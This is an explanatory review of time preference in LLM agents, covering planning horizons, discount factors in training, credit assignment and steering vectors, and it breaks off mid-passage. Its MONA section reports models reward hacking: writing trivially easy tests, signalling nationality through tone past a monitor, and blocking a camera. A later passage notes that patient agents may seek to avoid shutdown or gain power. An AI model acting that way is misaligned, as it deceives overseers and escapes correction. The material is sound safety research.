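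When disruptions lasted many weeks, the models still ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which they had identified a real problem. Deb and Krishnan warn that these figures don't measure how often the models failed to act. The models ran out less often in weeks when they missed the problem, probably because the worst problems are both easier to notice and harder to fix. Some shortages also resulted from orders placed weeks earlier.

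The gap between knowing and acting appears even in simpler tasks with no long delay. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, first calculating a value for each option that included a bonus if they had rarely tried it. According to Deb and Krishnan, 87% of the models' rationales were correct, yet the models favoured the best option they had already tried over the one they had just calculated to be best.

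Reasoning can narrow this gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models used a tool when they needed one. It compared how often each model recognised the need but didn't use the tool with how often it used the tool without recognising the need. The first was more common by 43 percentage points in the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, and by 2 in its reasoning version. This test covered one decision at a time. In SMB Bench, agents could reason every morning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol still didn't carry out most of their restocking plans.

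### Choosing one step at a time

An agent may also neglect a later cost because it never considers what comes after the next step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using tasks without uncertainty. The agent had to answer a question by following links, one at a time, through a network of facts from a starting entity to the answer. Every network contained at least one such route. The researchers kept the model the same, usually the small Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and changed only how it chose its next move.

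The FLARE study compared four methods. The step-by-step method takes the move with the highest immediate score, and beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far. Lookahead simulates two steps before choosing. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates many routes of up to three steps and uses their outcomes to revise the value of the first move. It then makes that move and plans again.

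To measure short-sightedness, researchers identified traps among the possible first moves. A trap is a move that has one of the highest immediate scores but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, when at least one other first move leads to the answer.

| | Step by step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a trap on the first move | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
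| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reaches the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The first move largely decided the outcome. When Wang and colleagues forced every method to start with a correct move, the methods did equally well, and when they forced every method to start with a trap, all of them failed. Beam search keeps more routes under consideration, but this didn't prevent the mistake because it still ranked them by their immediate scores.

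The step-by-step method can miss an arbitrarily large reward. Suppose move A has a higher immediate score than move B, but A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of M on the next step. The step-by-step method takes A however large M is, while an agent that looks one step further takes B. Looking further helps only up to a point, because a task's rewards can always lie just beyond the steps the agent considers. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that looks six steps ahead in a 90-step task loses at least 12 times the largest single reward.

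An agent that looks k steps ahead behaves as if its discount function gave full weight to the first k steps and none to the rest. Its choices alone therefore may not show whether it fails to look far ahead or discounts steeply. Letting the agent see further distinguishes the two, because a steep discounter would still give the later reward little weight. Lookahead cut the share of traps by more than half, so the model's weighting of later rewards wasn't the main problem here.

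The experiment is weaker evidence about agents in general because the researchers imposed the step-by-step rule. They argue that ordinary reasoning amounts to the same thing, but a model can reason about later steps before it acts. In their own tests in a simulated household, a model trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting completed 77.4% of its tasks, nearly as many as an agent using FLARE, which completed 77.8%. Newer reasoning models may therefore fall into fewer of these traps than the 2024 models did.

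### The subgoal that has to come first

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a related mistake in the same household environment. The researchers tested six systems that pick an action from a list and give a probability for each option. Three were decision models, which companies build for this purpose, and three were general language models with reasoning turned off.

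Some tasks had two subgoals that the agent could complete in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. Others had a fixed order, such as heating a mug and then putting it on a table. JEV, one of the decision models, completed 70.8% of the tasks that allowed either order but only 14.7% of those with a fixed order. In many failures, the agent put the mug on the table without heating it.

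Liu and colleagues then collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object that it still had to heat, cool or clean. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions towards heating, cooling or cleaning it first. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, leaving only an instruction such as heating the mug, the probability of those necessary actions rose to 77.6%. All six systems shifted in this direction. They could identify the necessary step, but were less likely to choose it when the goal also included the easier subgoal.

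A reminder to consider dependencies between the requirements had little effect, changing success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. A worked example with a mug helped some systems more, raising the success rate of one version of Qwen3.8-27B from 41.7% to 58.3%.

Discounting could explain this pattern only if the model treats each subgoal as a reward in itself, because putting an unheated mug on the table doesn't complete the task. An impatient agent would then take the reward it can get now, and turn to the later one when the placement is removed. Moving the microwave closer or further away would test this explanation. The model's preference for placing the mug first should grow with the distance if it is discounting, and stay about the same if it simply prefers an action that matches the words of the goal.

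The systems' judgments of finished attempts suggest that poor foresight is at least part of the problem. In one attempt, an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. Given only the steps up to each action, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 for helping to achieve the goal and opening the microwave 0.20. Given the whole attempt, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. A low weight on later rewards would not explain why JEV gave the microwave step proper credit only when it had the steps that followed.

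## How training sets an agent's time horizon

Training can make an agent neglect later consequences by giving them too little weight, or none. Developers usually train agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. How late a consequence can come and still affect this learning depends mainly on the training discount factor γ and on when each attempt ends.

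Reinforcement learning algorithms try to maximise the discounted return, which adds up the rewards that follow an action and gives each one a weight that falls with distance:

G = R₁ + γ × R₂ + γ² × R₃ + …

If every step gave a reward of 1, the discounted sum of rewards would be 1 / (1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Rewards at and beyond the horizon still count, but with less weight the further away they are. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004%. An algorithm with this setting would therefore favour 1 point now over 20,000 points 1,000 steps later. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the effective horizon to 1,000 steps.

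### What counts as a step

A value of γ is meaningful only if the step it applies to is defined. Suppose the invoice agent works on a disputed bill for ten days and takes 20 turns, each a complete message or tool call of 500 tokens. With γ = 0.99 per day, the customer's final payment has a weight of 0.90 at the start. With the same γ per turn, the weight is 0.82, and with the same γ per token, it is practically zero. To match 0.99 per turn, γ would have to be about 0.99998 per token.

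Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that when γ = 1, the return is the same whether time is counted in tokens or in turns, provided that the rewards and stopping rules are the same.

A discount factor γ below 1 can noticeably change an agent's behaviour. *GEM* (2025), a set of training environments for agents, had a small Qwen3 model guess a number between 1 and 50. After each wrong guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. When γ was applied per turn, smaller values led to fewer guesses and pushed the model towards binary search, which never needs more than six guesses.

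### No discount, one reward at the end

Nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. A model's answer always ends, so it doesn't need the γ below 1 that keeps the return finite in a never-ending task. Developers often use verifiable rewards, which a program can check, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. The model then receives a single reward at the end, which counts in full for every token before it when γ = 1. With γ = 0.999 per token, the same reward would be worth 0.61 at the start of a 500-token answer and 0.14 at the start of a 2,000-token one, so the model would learn to keep its answers short.

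Even when γ is 1, an agent's horizon ends with the episode (one complete attempt at a task), because anything that happens afterward has no weight. If the invoice agent's episodes end when it sends its reply, a customer who cancels an order two weeks later has no effect on what it learns. To account for later effects, the developer has to make the episode longer or include an estimate of them in the final reward, as SMB Bench does for lost customers.

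Length limits shorten the horizon further. Yang and colleagues describe one method that gives no reward to any answer over a token limit and tightens the limit during training. Another applies a penalty that grows with the overrun. Because these rules measure text rather than time, an agent trained under them could learn to skip a check that takes 2,000 tokens and ten seconds, yet wait a week for a reply if waiting uses only one line of text.

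A discount factor γ slightly below 1 can shorten a model's answers, as a length penalty does. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, answers became 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% shorter for Llama 3 8B, with almost no change in accuracy.

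They also prove that, if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximises accuracy first and uses length only to break ties. Suppose a model can give a 100-token answer that is right 80% of the time or a 300-token answer that is right 90% of the time. The longer answer has the higher discounted reward if

0.9 × γ^300 > 0.8 × γ^100

which requires a γ above about 0.9994. At 0.999, training would favour the short answer and give up ten points of accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues looked for the shortest answers that didn't lower accuracy during training, so the equal accuracy partly reflects how they chose γ. When they discounted every token instead of just the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, in part because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

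Subtracting a fixed penalty per token can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns. For example, with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 500-token attempt with a 1% chance of success has an expected score of 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so giving up immediately is better. With discounting at γ = 0.9999 instead of a penalty, the attempt is worth about 0.0095, so trying is still better than giving up. However, discounting also shortens the agent's horizon by weakening the influence of distant rewards.

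### Which action earned the reward?

A long horizon doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, which is to determine which of many actions deserve the reward. GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so every action in the successful attempt gets a score of +0.75 and every action in the others gets −0.25 (before scaling). GRPO therefore reinforces a pointless search in the successful attempt and discourages a good search in a failed one.

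Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel out, but longer tasks allow more of them. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO becomes unstable as interactions grow longer, and that reward sometimes collapses suddenly. One reason is that the chance of success changes during an attempt. After a good search, it may be far above the group's average, but GRPO still compares the outcome with that average.

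PPO, an older method, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from each point in the task. If the prediction rises from 30% to 70% after a search, the search gets credit for the difference. Jiang and colleagues found PPO more stable than GRPO but slower, because the critic has to learn first.

Methods with a critic often weaken credit by a second factor, λ, at each step back. λ controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic's predictions instead of later results, and it doesn't change the goal. Its effect also depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. With λ = 0.95 and eight turns of 500 tokens, a surprise in the last turn keeps 70% of its weight when credit reaches the first turn if λ applies per turn, and almost none if it applies per token. Ren and colleagues found that a critic's predictions changed mostly between turns rather than within them.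 Their method passes credit back turn by turn and then adjusts it for individual tokens, which improved results on search, tool-use and automation tasks.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, needs no critic. It collects successful attempts and uses a small embedding model to map each action, together with its situation, to a point in space, so that two wordings of the same search query land close together. It then compares where the agent's actions lie with where those from successful attempts lie, and gives a higher score to actions in regions more typical of successful attempts. The method averages this score with the usual one for the whole attempt, so actions within one attempt can receive different credit.

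With Qwen2.5 7B, the average score on seven question-answering tests rose from 39.5% under GRPO to about 44%, and success in a crafting game rose from 87% to 93%. The extra calculation took less than 1% of the training time. However, an action may resemble those in successful attempts without having caused the success. For instance, if an agent double-checks its answers mostly on easy questions, double-checking would get credit for successes that happened because the questions were easy.

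### Training an agent on delayed losses

Bansal and colleagues also used SMB Bench, the simulated produce wholesaler from the previous section, to test directly whether training helps an agent handle consequences that arrive weeks later. They first tried imitation, training Qwen3.6-35B on 65,235 tool calls from other models' profitable runs. They then had it take over 24 runs on day 60. It stopped early in 17 of them because of errors such as malformed commands, and it never earned more than the original run had.

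They then trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning. They took a recorded run by a stronger model, restored the business to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen continue to the end of the quarter four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if the quarter's profit beat the recorded run's, and 0 otherwise. Every token in a continuation received the same credit, with no discount for its distance from the reward. Training used only 64 continuations, in 16 groups of four, and half of the groups provided no training signal because all four continuations had the same result.

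A reward in dollars worked worse. It counted a crashed run as a $65,000 loss, so one crash made the other three attempts look good even when they had earned over $3,000 less than the recorded run.

In the final test, the trained and untrained versions each ran 12 quarters of a business that neither had seen before. Both had the same instructions, which included turning on cover for all customers from the first day.

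| Per quarter, unless stated otherwise | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times the agent reversed customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Share of quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 25% | 8% |
| Recognised in its reasoning that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be between a loss of about $700 and a gain of about $3,700. The drop in severe losses is also uncertain, because the number of quarters with such losses only fell from three to one. The clearest change is that the trained model kept its protection of customers in place. In its worst quarter, the untrained model misread one normal order of onions and switched that protection off 31 times in two days, which cost it $4,177 in future orders.

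Recognition barely changed, so training seems to have improved how consistently the model acted rather than what it understood. This fits the earlier finding that agents often wrote down the right plan and didn't carry it out. The result doesn't show that the model became more patient, since Bansal and colleagues didn't measure its time preference.

The trained model still lost money, partly because it kept too little stock. It held enough for 0.89 days, while deliveries took 1.32 days on average, and it spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a rule in the instructions limiting stock was the cause. The training horizon may also have contributed, because each continuation covered at most the last 30 days, so the model never practised the early decisions that determine how much stock and cash the business has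 later.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A longer horizon also gives an agent more opportunity for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately shorten the horizon to prevent hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits it only with

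immediate reward + overseer's approval

which amounts to setting γ to 0. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

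In the second, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. By construction, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decisions.

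The third setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent can hack the task by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes five steps, it scores 0.95, and if the hack takes fifteen, it scores 1.85, so an agent trained on the total learns the hack. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so an agent trained with MONA has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published results that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

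Those figures assume a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the overseer with a trained classifier, the best version still produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The agent had at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little.

The source of the approval matters more. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned. If approval depends on results, the agent can again gain by setting up a later step. MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as a program that just lists the answers its tests expect. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The method can also rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand,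 and in 2025 its designers did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

### Why γ is not the model's time preference

The training discount factor, γ, determines how much a reward counts based on how many steps after the action it arrives. A model's discount rate describes how it chooses between payments when a question gives their dates. When the invoice agent recommends taking $100 now over $120 in ten days, those ten days need not pass during training. If a grader rewards that recommendation, training will teach the model to take money now even at γ = 1. A grader who prefers the $120 can teach it to wait even at γ = 0, because the reward follows the answer immediately.

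An agent's time preference can match the discount factor (γ) used in training when the agent learns only from rewards and experiences the delay itself. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the marshmallow experiment, with one candy now or two later (*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, 2024). At γ = 0.3, two candies one step later are worth 0.6 of a candy now, and the network took the single candy. Language models are different because they learn from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins.

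### Where stated impatience might come from

Models' answers may be impatient partly because they imitate how people write about wanting things now in the text used for training. Coletta and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could imitate impatient people on request. When playing a two-year-old, it took one candy now instead of two in two hours, but when playing a five-year-old, it waited. It also played students who had to miss one of four increasingly good films to write a report, and it delayed the report longer when the student had poor grades. Small networks trained to imitate these answers showed the same patterns.

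This shows that a model can reproduce human impatience and pass it on through examples, without any discounting in the training. But the prompts asked for a small child or a film-loving student, so the results don't explain what a model chooses by default. The best evidence on that is still indirect. For example, some models in Mazyaki and colleagues' study explained their choices by what most people would do.

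The other suggested source is training that rewards quick, decisive answers, which Cook and colleagues proposed as an explanation for their job-search results. There is less evidence for this. They didn't compare models before and after such training, and a preference for short answers needn't carry over to choices about money, since a model can recommend waiting ten years in one sentence.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the low discount rates of newer models, which also learn from human text and from ratings of their answers. These models' better arithmetic may override both influences when a question is about money. If so, those influences should be easier to find in choices without an obvious rate of return.

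Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking one model the same questions after each stage of its training. If impatience comes from human text, it should appear after the first stage, when the model has only learned to continue text. If it comes from training for satisfaction, it should appear or grow after that training. Ayoub and colleagues' models would allow a related test, because they come in pairs trained with and without discounting. If the discounted versions also preferred earlier payments, γ would have affected the model's time preference.

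## Time preference inside the network

If a model learns patience in training, its network must store it in some form. In open models, researchers have found internal activity that predicts whether an answer favours the short or the long term. By altering this activity, they have shifted the models' choices about money without retraining. It is less clear whether they changed time preference itself, because the same activity may also reflect caution, urgency or an abstract style of answer.

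### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and passes them on. The attention part of the layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's activations separately.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict something, such as whether an answer favours the short or the long term. Activation patching copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, to see whether the answer changes. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a vector v, to the activations while the model runs:

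new activations = old activations + α × v

The strength α sets how hard the vector pushes, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

A probe can only show that information is present. It might detect from the invoice agent's activations that a payment is ten days away, even if the date has no effect on the agent's reply. Patching and steering are stronger tests because they change the activations and measure the effect on the answer.

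### Where a small model settles its choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, numbered 0 to 35. This model always answers without reasoning first, which makes it easier to match up the tokens of two prompts for patching.

Researchers trained probes on pairs of answers that never mentioned time. One pair contrasted an organisation focusing on troubleshooting with one building its culture and capabilities. The probes' accuracy rose from about 80% in the first layer to over 95% around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2% in layer 26, or about one error in 120 answers.

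When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer, so the probes' accuracy did not come from an ability to fit any labels. The layer 26 probe also correctly classified over 95% of answers in a second set that, unlike its training examples, mentioned time, such as products to ship this quarter or technologies that matter in 20 years. It had therefore learned more than the vocabulary of its training examples. But accuracy was already 80% in the first layer, which does little more than look up the words, and this suggests that much of the answer can be predicted from word choice.

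The patching experiment used 71 pairs of investment questions that offered a smaller sum soon or a larger one years later. Swapping in the attention output of layer 24 from the other prompt in the pair disrupted the model's choice most, with a score of 0.56, where 1 would be a complete switch. The next three highest scores, between 0.24 and 0.31, came from the attention part of layer 21 and the feed-forward parts of layers 35 and 31. Restoring the original output of one of the attention parts in a disrupted run had a smaller effect than corrupting it, so the model relies on these parts, but none of them determines the choice alone.

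A faster method, which estimates each part's effect from gradients instead of swapping anything, also identified the attention part of layer 24. Together with the probes, these analyses locate the activity behind the model's choices in layers 17 to 35.

That range covers 19 of the 36 layers, so the agreement narrows the search only to about half of the network. The agreement on layer 24 is more specific. But in the gradient analysis of questions without deadlines, no single attention head or neuron accounted for more than about 1% of the total effect, which suggests that the preference is spread across many heads and neurons.

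These layers are also involved in other tasks. The attention part of layer 24 mattered when the model judged whether a single goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say this could reflect a shared representation of time or only a shared mechanism for choosing between two answers. Probes on layers 19 to 31 could also predict with about 95% accuracy how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, a property unrelated to time preference.

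Most of the patching evidence comes from questions with a deadline, which can determine the model's choice regardless of how patient it is. Both prompts stated a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and only ten pairs had no deadline in either prompt. In those ten pairs, the feed-forward parts had little effect, and the effect of attention was concentrated in layers 21 and 22 rather than 24. The late feed-forward parts therefore probably process the deadline. Layer 24 may still matter for time preference, since it stood out in the gradient analysis of questions without deadlines, but ten pairs are too few to establish its role.

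### From a time horizon to a choice

To see how the model represents time, the researchers recorded its activations on 4,588 investment prompts with time horizons from one second to five centuries, or no horizon. They plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. The horizons appeared in order along a curve, from seconds to centuries.

The direction of this ordering kept changing within the prompt, with short horizons at one end of the plot after one section and at the opposite end after another. It settled at the marker that ends the user's turn. There, the prompts on which the model would choose the earlier payment still overlapped with those on which it would choose the later one. Three tokens later, at the word that labels the reply as the assistant's, the two groups had separated. The attention output changed in the same way over these tokens, so Rios-Sialer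 and colleagues conclude that attention turns the horizon into a binary preference just before the reply begins.

The plots show when the groups separate but not why. Just before the reply, the groups were already distinct in the first layer, which has barely processed the prompt. This separation probably reflects features of the prompt that predict the choice, such as a short deadline, rather than a decision by the network.

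An orderly representation of time also doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Under deadlines of one to five years, the same model nearly always took whichever payment came first.

### Steering before the choice is made

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then turned a probe's direction into a steering vector. On 20 new questions, the average log-odds of the long-term answer rose from 0.17 without steering to 1.39 with a strength of 50 at layer 22. The odds therefore rose by a factor of

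e^(1.39 − 0.17) = 3.4

For a question with the average score, this raised the probability of the long-term answer from 54% to 80%. Negative strengths lowered it. On open-ended questions, increasing the strength moved the model's advice from dealing with immediate problems towards long-term strategy.

Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probes were most accurate. In a patching experiment on a single pair of prompts, restoring the original activations at layer 18 recovered about 5% of the original choice, while restoring them at layer 19 recovered about half. This suggests that the choice starts forming around layer 19. By layer 26 it is easy to detect but hard to change, so steering at the layer with the most accurate probe would be too late.

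### Changing the price of waiting

Mráz and Shenk tested whether a direction learned from general advice would also change choices about money. They used Qwen3-32B, a larger model with 64 layers, with its reasoning turned off. For each of 400 questions, they recorded the activations for a short-term and a long-term answer. A project plan, for example, could consider what the team can deliver in 30 days or where it wants to be in ten years. The vector was the difference between the two averages:

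v = average for long-term answers − average for short-term answers

A probe using this direction correctly classified 96% of the answers to 100 new questions. Its best accuracy was 77% on a set without explicit time words, so the direction partly reflects date-related wording.

Without steering, the model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time on the 100 new questions. Steering with the learned vector at layer 44 raised this share to 93% at a strength of 128 and lowered it to 34% at −128. Random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the learned one, changed the share by at most 5.6 percentage points.

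The researchers then asked the model whether a user should take a sum now or a larger sum later. They summarised its choices with the area-equivalent multiplier, which estimates how many times larger the later payment must be for the model to recommend waiting. The table gives the results for layer 40, with the multiplier averaged over delays from one hour to ten years.

| Steering | Average multiplier | Share of answers choosing the later sum |
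|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term (−128) | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term (+128) | 1.12 | 80% |

With the strongest short-term steering, the model took money now over a sum 100 times as large in ten years, the largest multiple the experiment offered. With the strongest long-term steering, it was willing to wait ten years for about 1.8 times as much. The multiples it required therefore differed by a factor of more than 56. They correspond to returns of at least 58% a year under short-term steering and about 6% a year under long-term steering. The difference was unusually large at ten years, and the median factor across the delays was 4.9.

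The effect of steering fits a change in how the model treats delay better than it fits a bias toward saying "now" or "later" whatever the offer. Such a bias should also show up at short delays, but most of the change came at long ones.

Random vectors also changed the multiplier, but not in a consistent direction, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. With the learned vector, the average multiplier under short-term steering was 4.6 to 14.5 times the average under long-term steering, depending on the layer. With random vectors, this ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69.

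### When the push is too strong

The interventions were large. In the test on general questions, a vector with a strength of 128 was 36% to 63% as long as the model's typical activations, depending on the layer. Changing the activations that much can affect far more than the choice between now and later.

Mráz and Shenk looked for such effects with TravelPlanner, a test in which the model writes multi-day itineraries. They measured the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed on 180 requests. Moderate long-term steering raised this share, and short-term steering lowered it. Long-term steering at a strength of 128 also lowered it, probably because the text became less coherent.

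The gain from moderate steering is hard to interpret. Hardly any plans met all the requirements without steering, and the researchers don't know which additional checks the steered model passed. The vector may have helped the model consider the whole trip, or it may have changed something else about how it writes plans.

In the smaller Qwen model, output quality declined at a steering strength of 60, not far above the 50 that worked best. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's representations of time horizons lie on a curve, while a steering vector pushes in a straight line. A small push stays close to the curve, but a large one produces activations unlike any the model normally has.

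### Time, urgency or abstraction

A steering vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets of examples used to make it. In one of Mráz and Shenk's questions, about a failing system, the short-term answer was to contain the damage and the long-term answer was to redesign the architecture. The long-term answer is also more abstract, less urgent and more concerned with prevention. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector may capture this broader style as well as time, although its effect on choices about money suggests that time preference is at least part of what it captures.

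*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes showing the model a question with a short-sighted and a far-sighted option, then recording its activations after the answer "A" and after the answer "B". Both recordings follow the same question and options, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the resulting vector. But the far-sighted option could still be more abstract, in which case the vector might reflect abstractness as well as time preference.

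Researchers can also build the vector from a model's choices instead of from contrasting words. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this for risk in Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They measured the model's preferences between gambles, then looked for a direction in its activations that matched them. For time preference, researchers could look for a direction that tracks a model's indifference points across many amounts and delays.

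### Patience or tolerance for risk

Risk is harder to separate from time, because a later payment may never arrive. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), used contrasting prompts to find a direction that ordered several models' choices between lotteries from cautious to risk-seeking. They then made small changes along this direction and asked the models to choose between earlier and later rewards. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the implied discount rate, and steering towards caution raised it. The same changes had only a weak effect on how the models shared money.

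In people, the relationship is reversed, and those who are more cautious tend to be more patient. In a talk on the same study, Leng (2026) suggested that risk and patience are connected differently inside language models.

The result doesn't require any change in time preference, however. Suppose the invoice agent doesn't discount at all but thinks there is a 10% chance that the customer won't pay the $120. If it is neutral towards risk, the later payment is worth $108 to it, so it waits. If it is cautious and values money by its square root, it compares

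0.9 × √120 = 9.86 with √100 = 10

and takes the $100. Steering this agent from caution to neutrality would make it wait, and a researcher who assumed that the payment was certain would conclude that its discount rate had fallen. To check for this, the researcher could test the agent before and after steering on gambles that pay out immediately.

Cook and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their job-search experiment, because the search could end on any day. They built one set of control vectors (their name for steering vectors) from prompts that contrasted patience with impatience, and another from prompts that contrasted attitudes to risk. Neither set clearly worked better, so the experiment couldn't show which concept influenced the models' decisions.

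The results also varied by model. A risk vector moved Phi 4's estimated daily δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but no steering strength changed Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 did respond to steering in a simpler game about sharing money, where it normally kept everything but shared when a fairness vector was applied at extreme strength. Cook and colleagues suspect that the job search is too complex for this method, or that some preferences are spread too widely through the network for one vector to capture.

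The "atemporal mirrors" described earlier, questions in which a sum shrinks repeatedly but is paid immediately, would help separate time preference from these other concepts. If a steering vector changes only time preference, it should change a model's choices when payment is delayed but not its answers to the mirrors. A vector that changes both must affect something else, such as how the model does the arithmetic.

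Steering also needs to be compared with simply telling the model to think about the long term, but Mráz and Shenk did not report such a comparison. Mazyaki and colleagues found that most of the models they tested responded poorly to such instructions, so steering may have an advantage. But if one sentence in the invoice agent's prompt would make it wait for the $120, the firm has little reason to alter the agent's activations and risk damaging its other work.

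## How patient an agent should be

An agent that acts for someone has to trade off that person's present and future interests, which requires a discount rate. Patience also matters for safety, because an agent that gives weight to later outcomes may have reason to avoid shutdown or gain power.

### Whose discount rate?

Suppose a user who is leaving a job asks an agent which of three payments to accept: $10,000 now, $12,000 in two years or $13,500 in four. The user's past choices imply a discount rate of 30% a year, while the market interest rate is 4%. After some thought, the user says 8% would be right, because money is more useful to them while their children are young. Each rate favours a different payment:

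| Discount rate | $10,000 now | $12,000 in 2 years | $13,500 in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's past choices, 30% | **$10,000** | $7,101 | $4,727 |
| User's view on reflection, 8% | $10,000 | **$10,288** | $9,923 |
| Market, 4% | $10,000 | $11,095 | **$11,540** |

Suppose a user must choose between $10,000 now and $13,500 in four years. If they can borrow at 4%, the market rate gives the best answer however impatient they are. They can accept the $13,500, borrow $11,540 against it today and have $1,540 more than the immediate payment. But most people can't borrow at that rate. If the user owes $10,000 on a credit card at 20%, the debt will grow to $20,736 in four years, so they should take the $10,000 and pay it off. The agent needs to know the rate at which this user can borrow or save. For many other choices, such as whether to spend an evening learning a skill, there is no market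 rate.

Using the discount rate implied by the user's choices respects those choices, and the agent may not know better than the user. But the 30% rate could come from temptation or bad arithmetic. Enke and colleagues found that calculation errors explain much of the hyperbolic pattern in people's choices, and an agent that copied the user's rate would copy such errors too.

The discount rate the user would endorse on reflection seems closest to what they want, but it is the hardest to measure. One method is to ask well before any of the money is available, so that present bias affects every payment equally. But it isn't obvious that this earlier answer should override a later one, because Strotz did not consider people irrational for revising their plans. The agent might also persuade the user of its own view and treat the result as the user's reflection.

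An agent can reduce this risk by showing the user what each discount rate implies and letting them choose. A specific discount rate is also a better instruction than a general request to think long term. In Fish and colleagues' competence test, models almost always applied a stated rate correctly, while most of the models that Mazyaki and colleagues told to be future-oriented responded poorly.

### Help now and ability later

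A user's immediate and long-term interests can also conflict when they ask for help with a problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied this in three randomised trials with 1,222 people. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 had the solution to each problem and gave it on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all the problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the share they skipped measures persistence.

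The assistant improved performance while it was available, but the results on the last three problems were worse:

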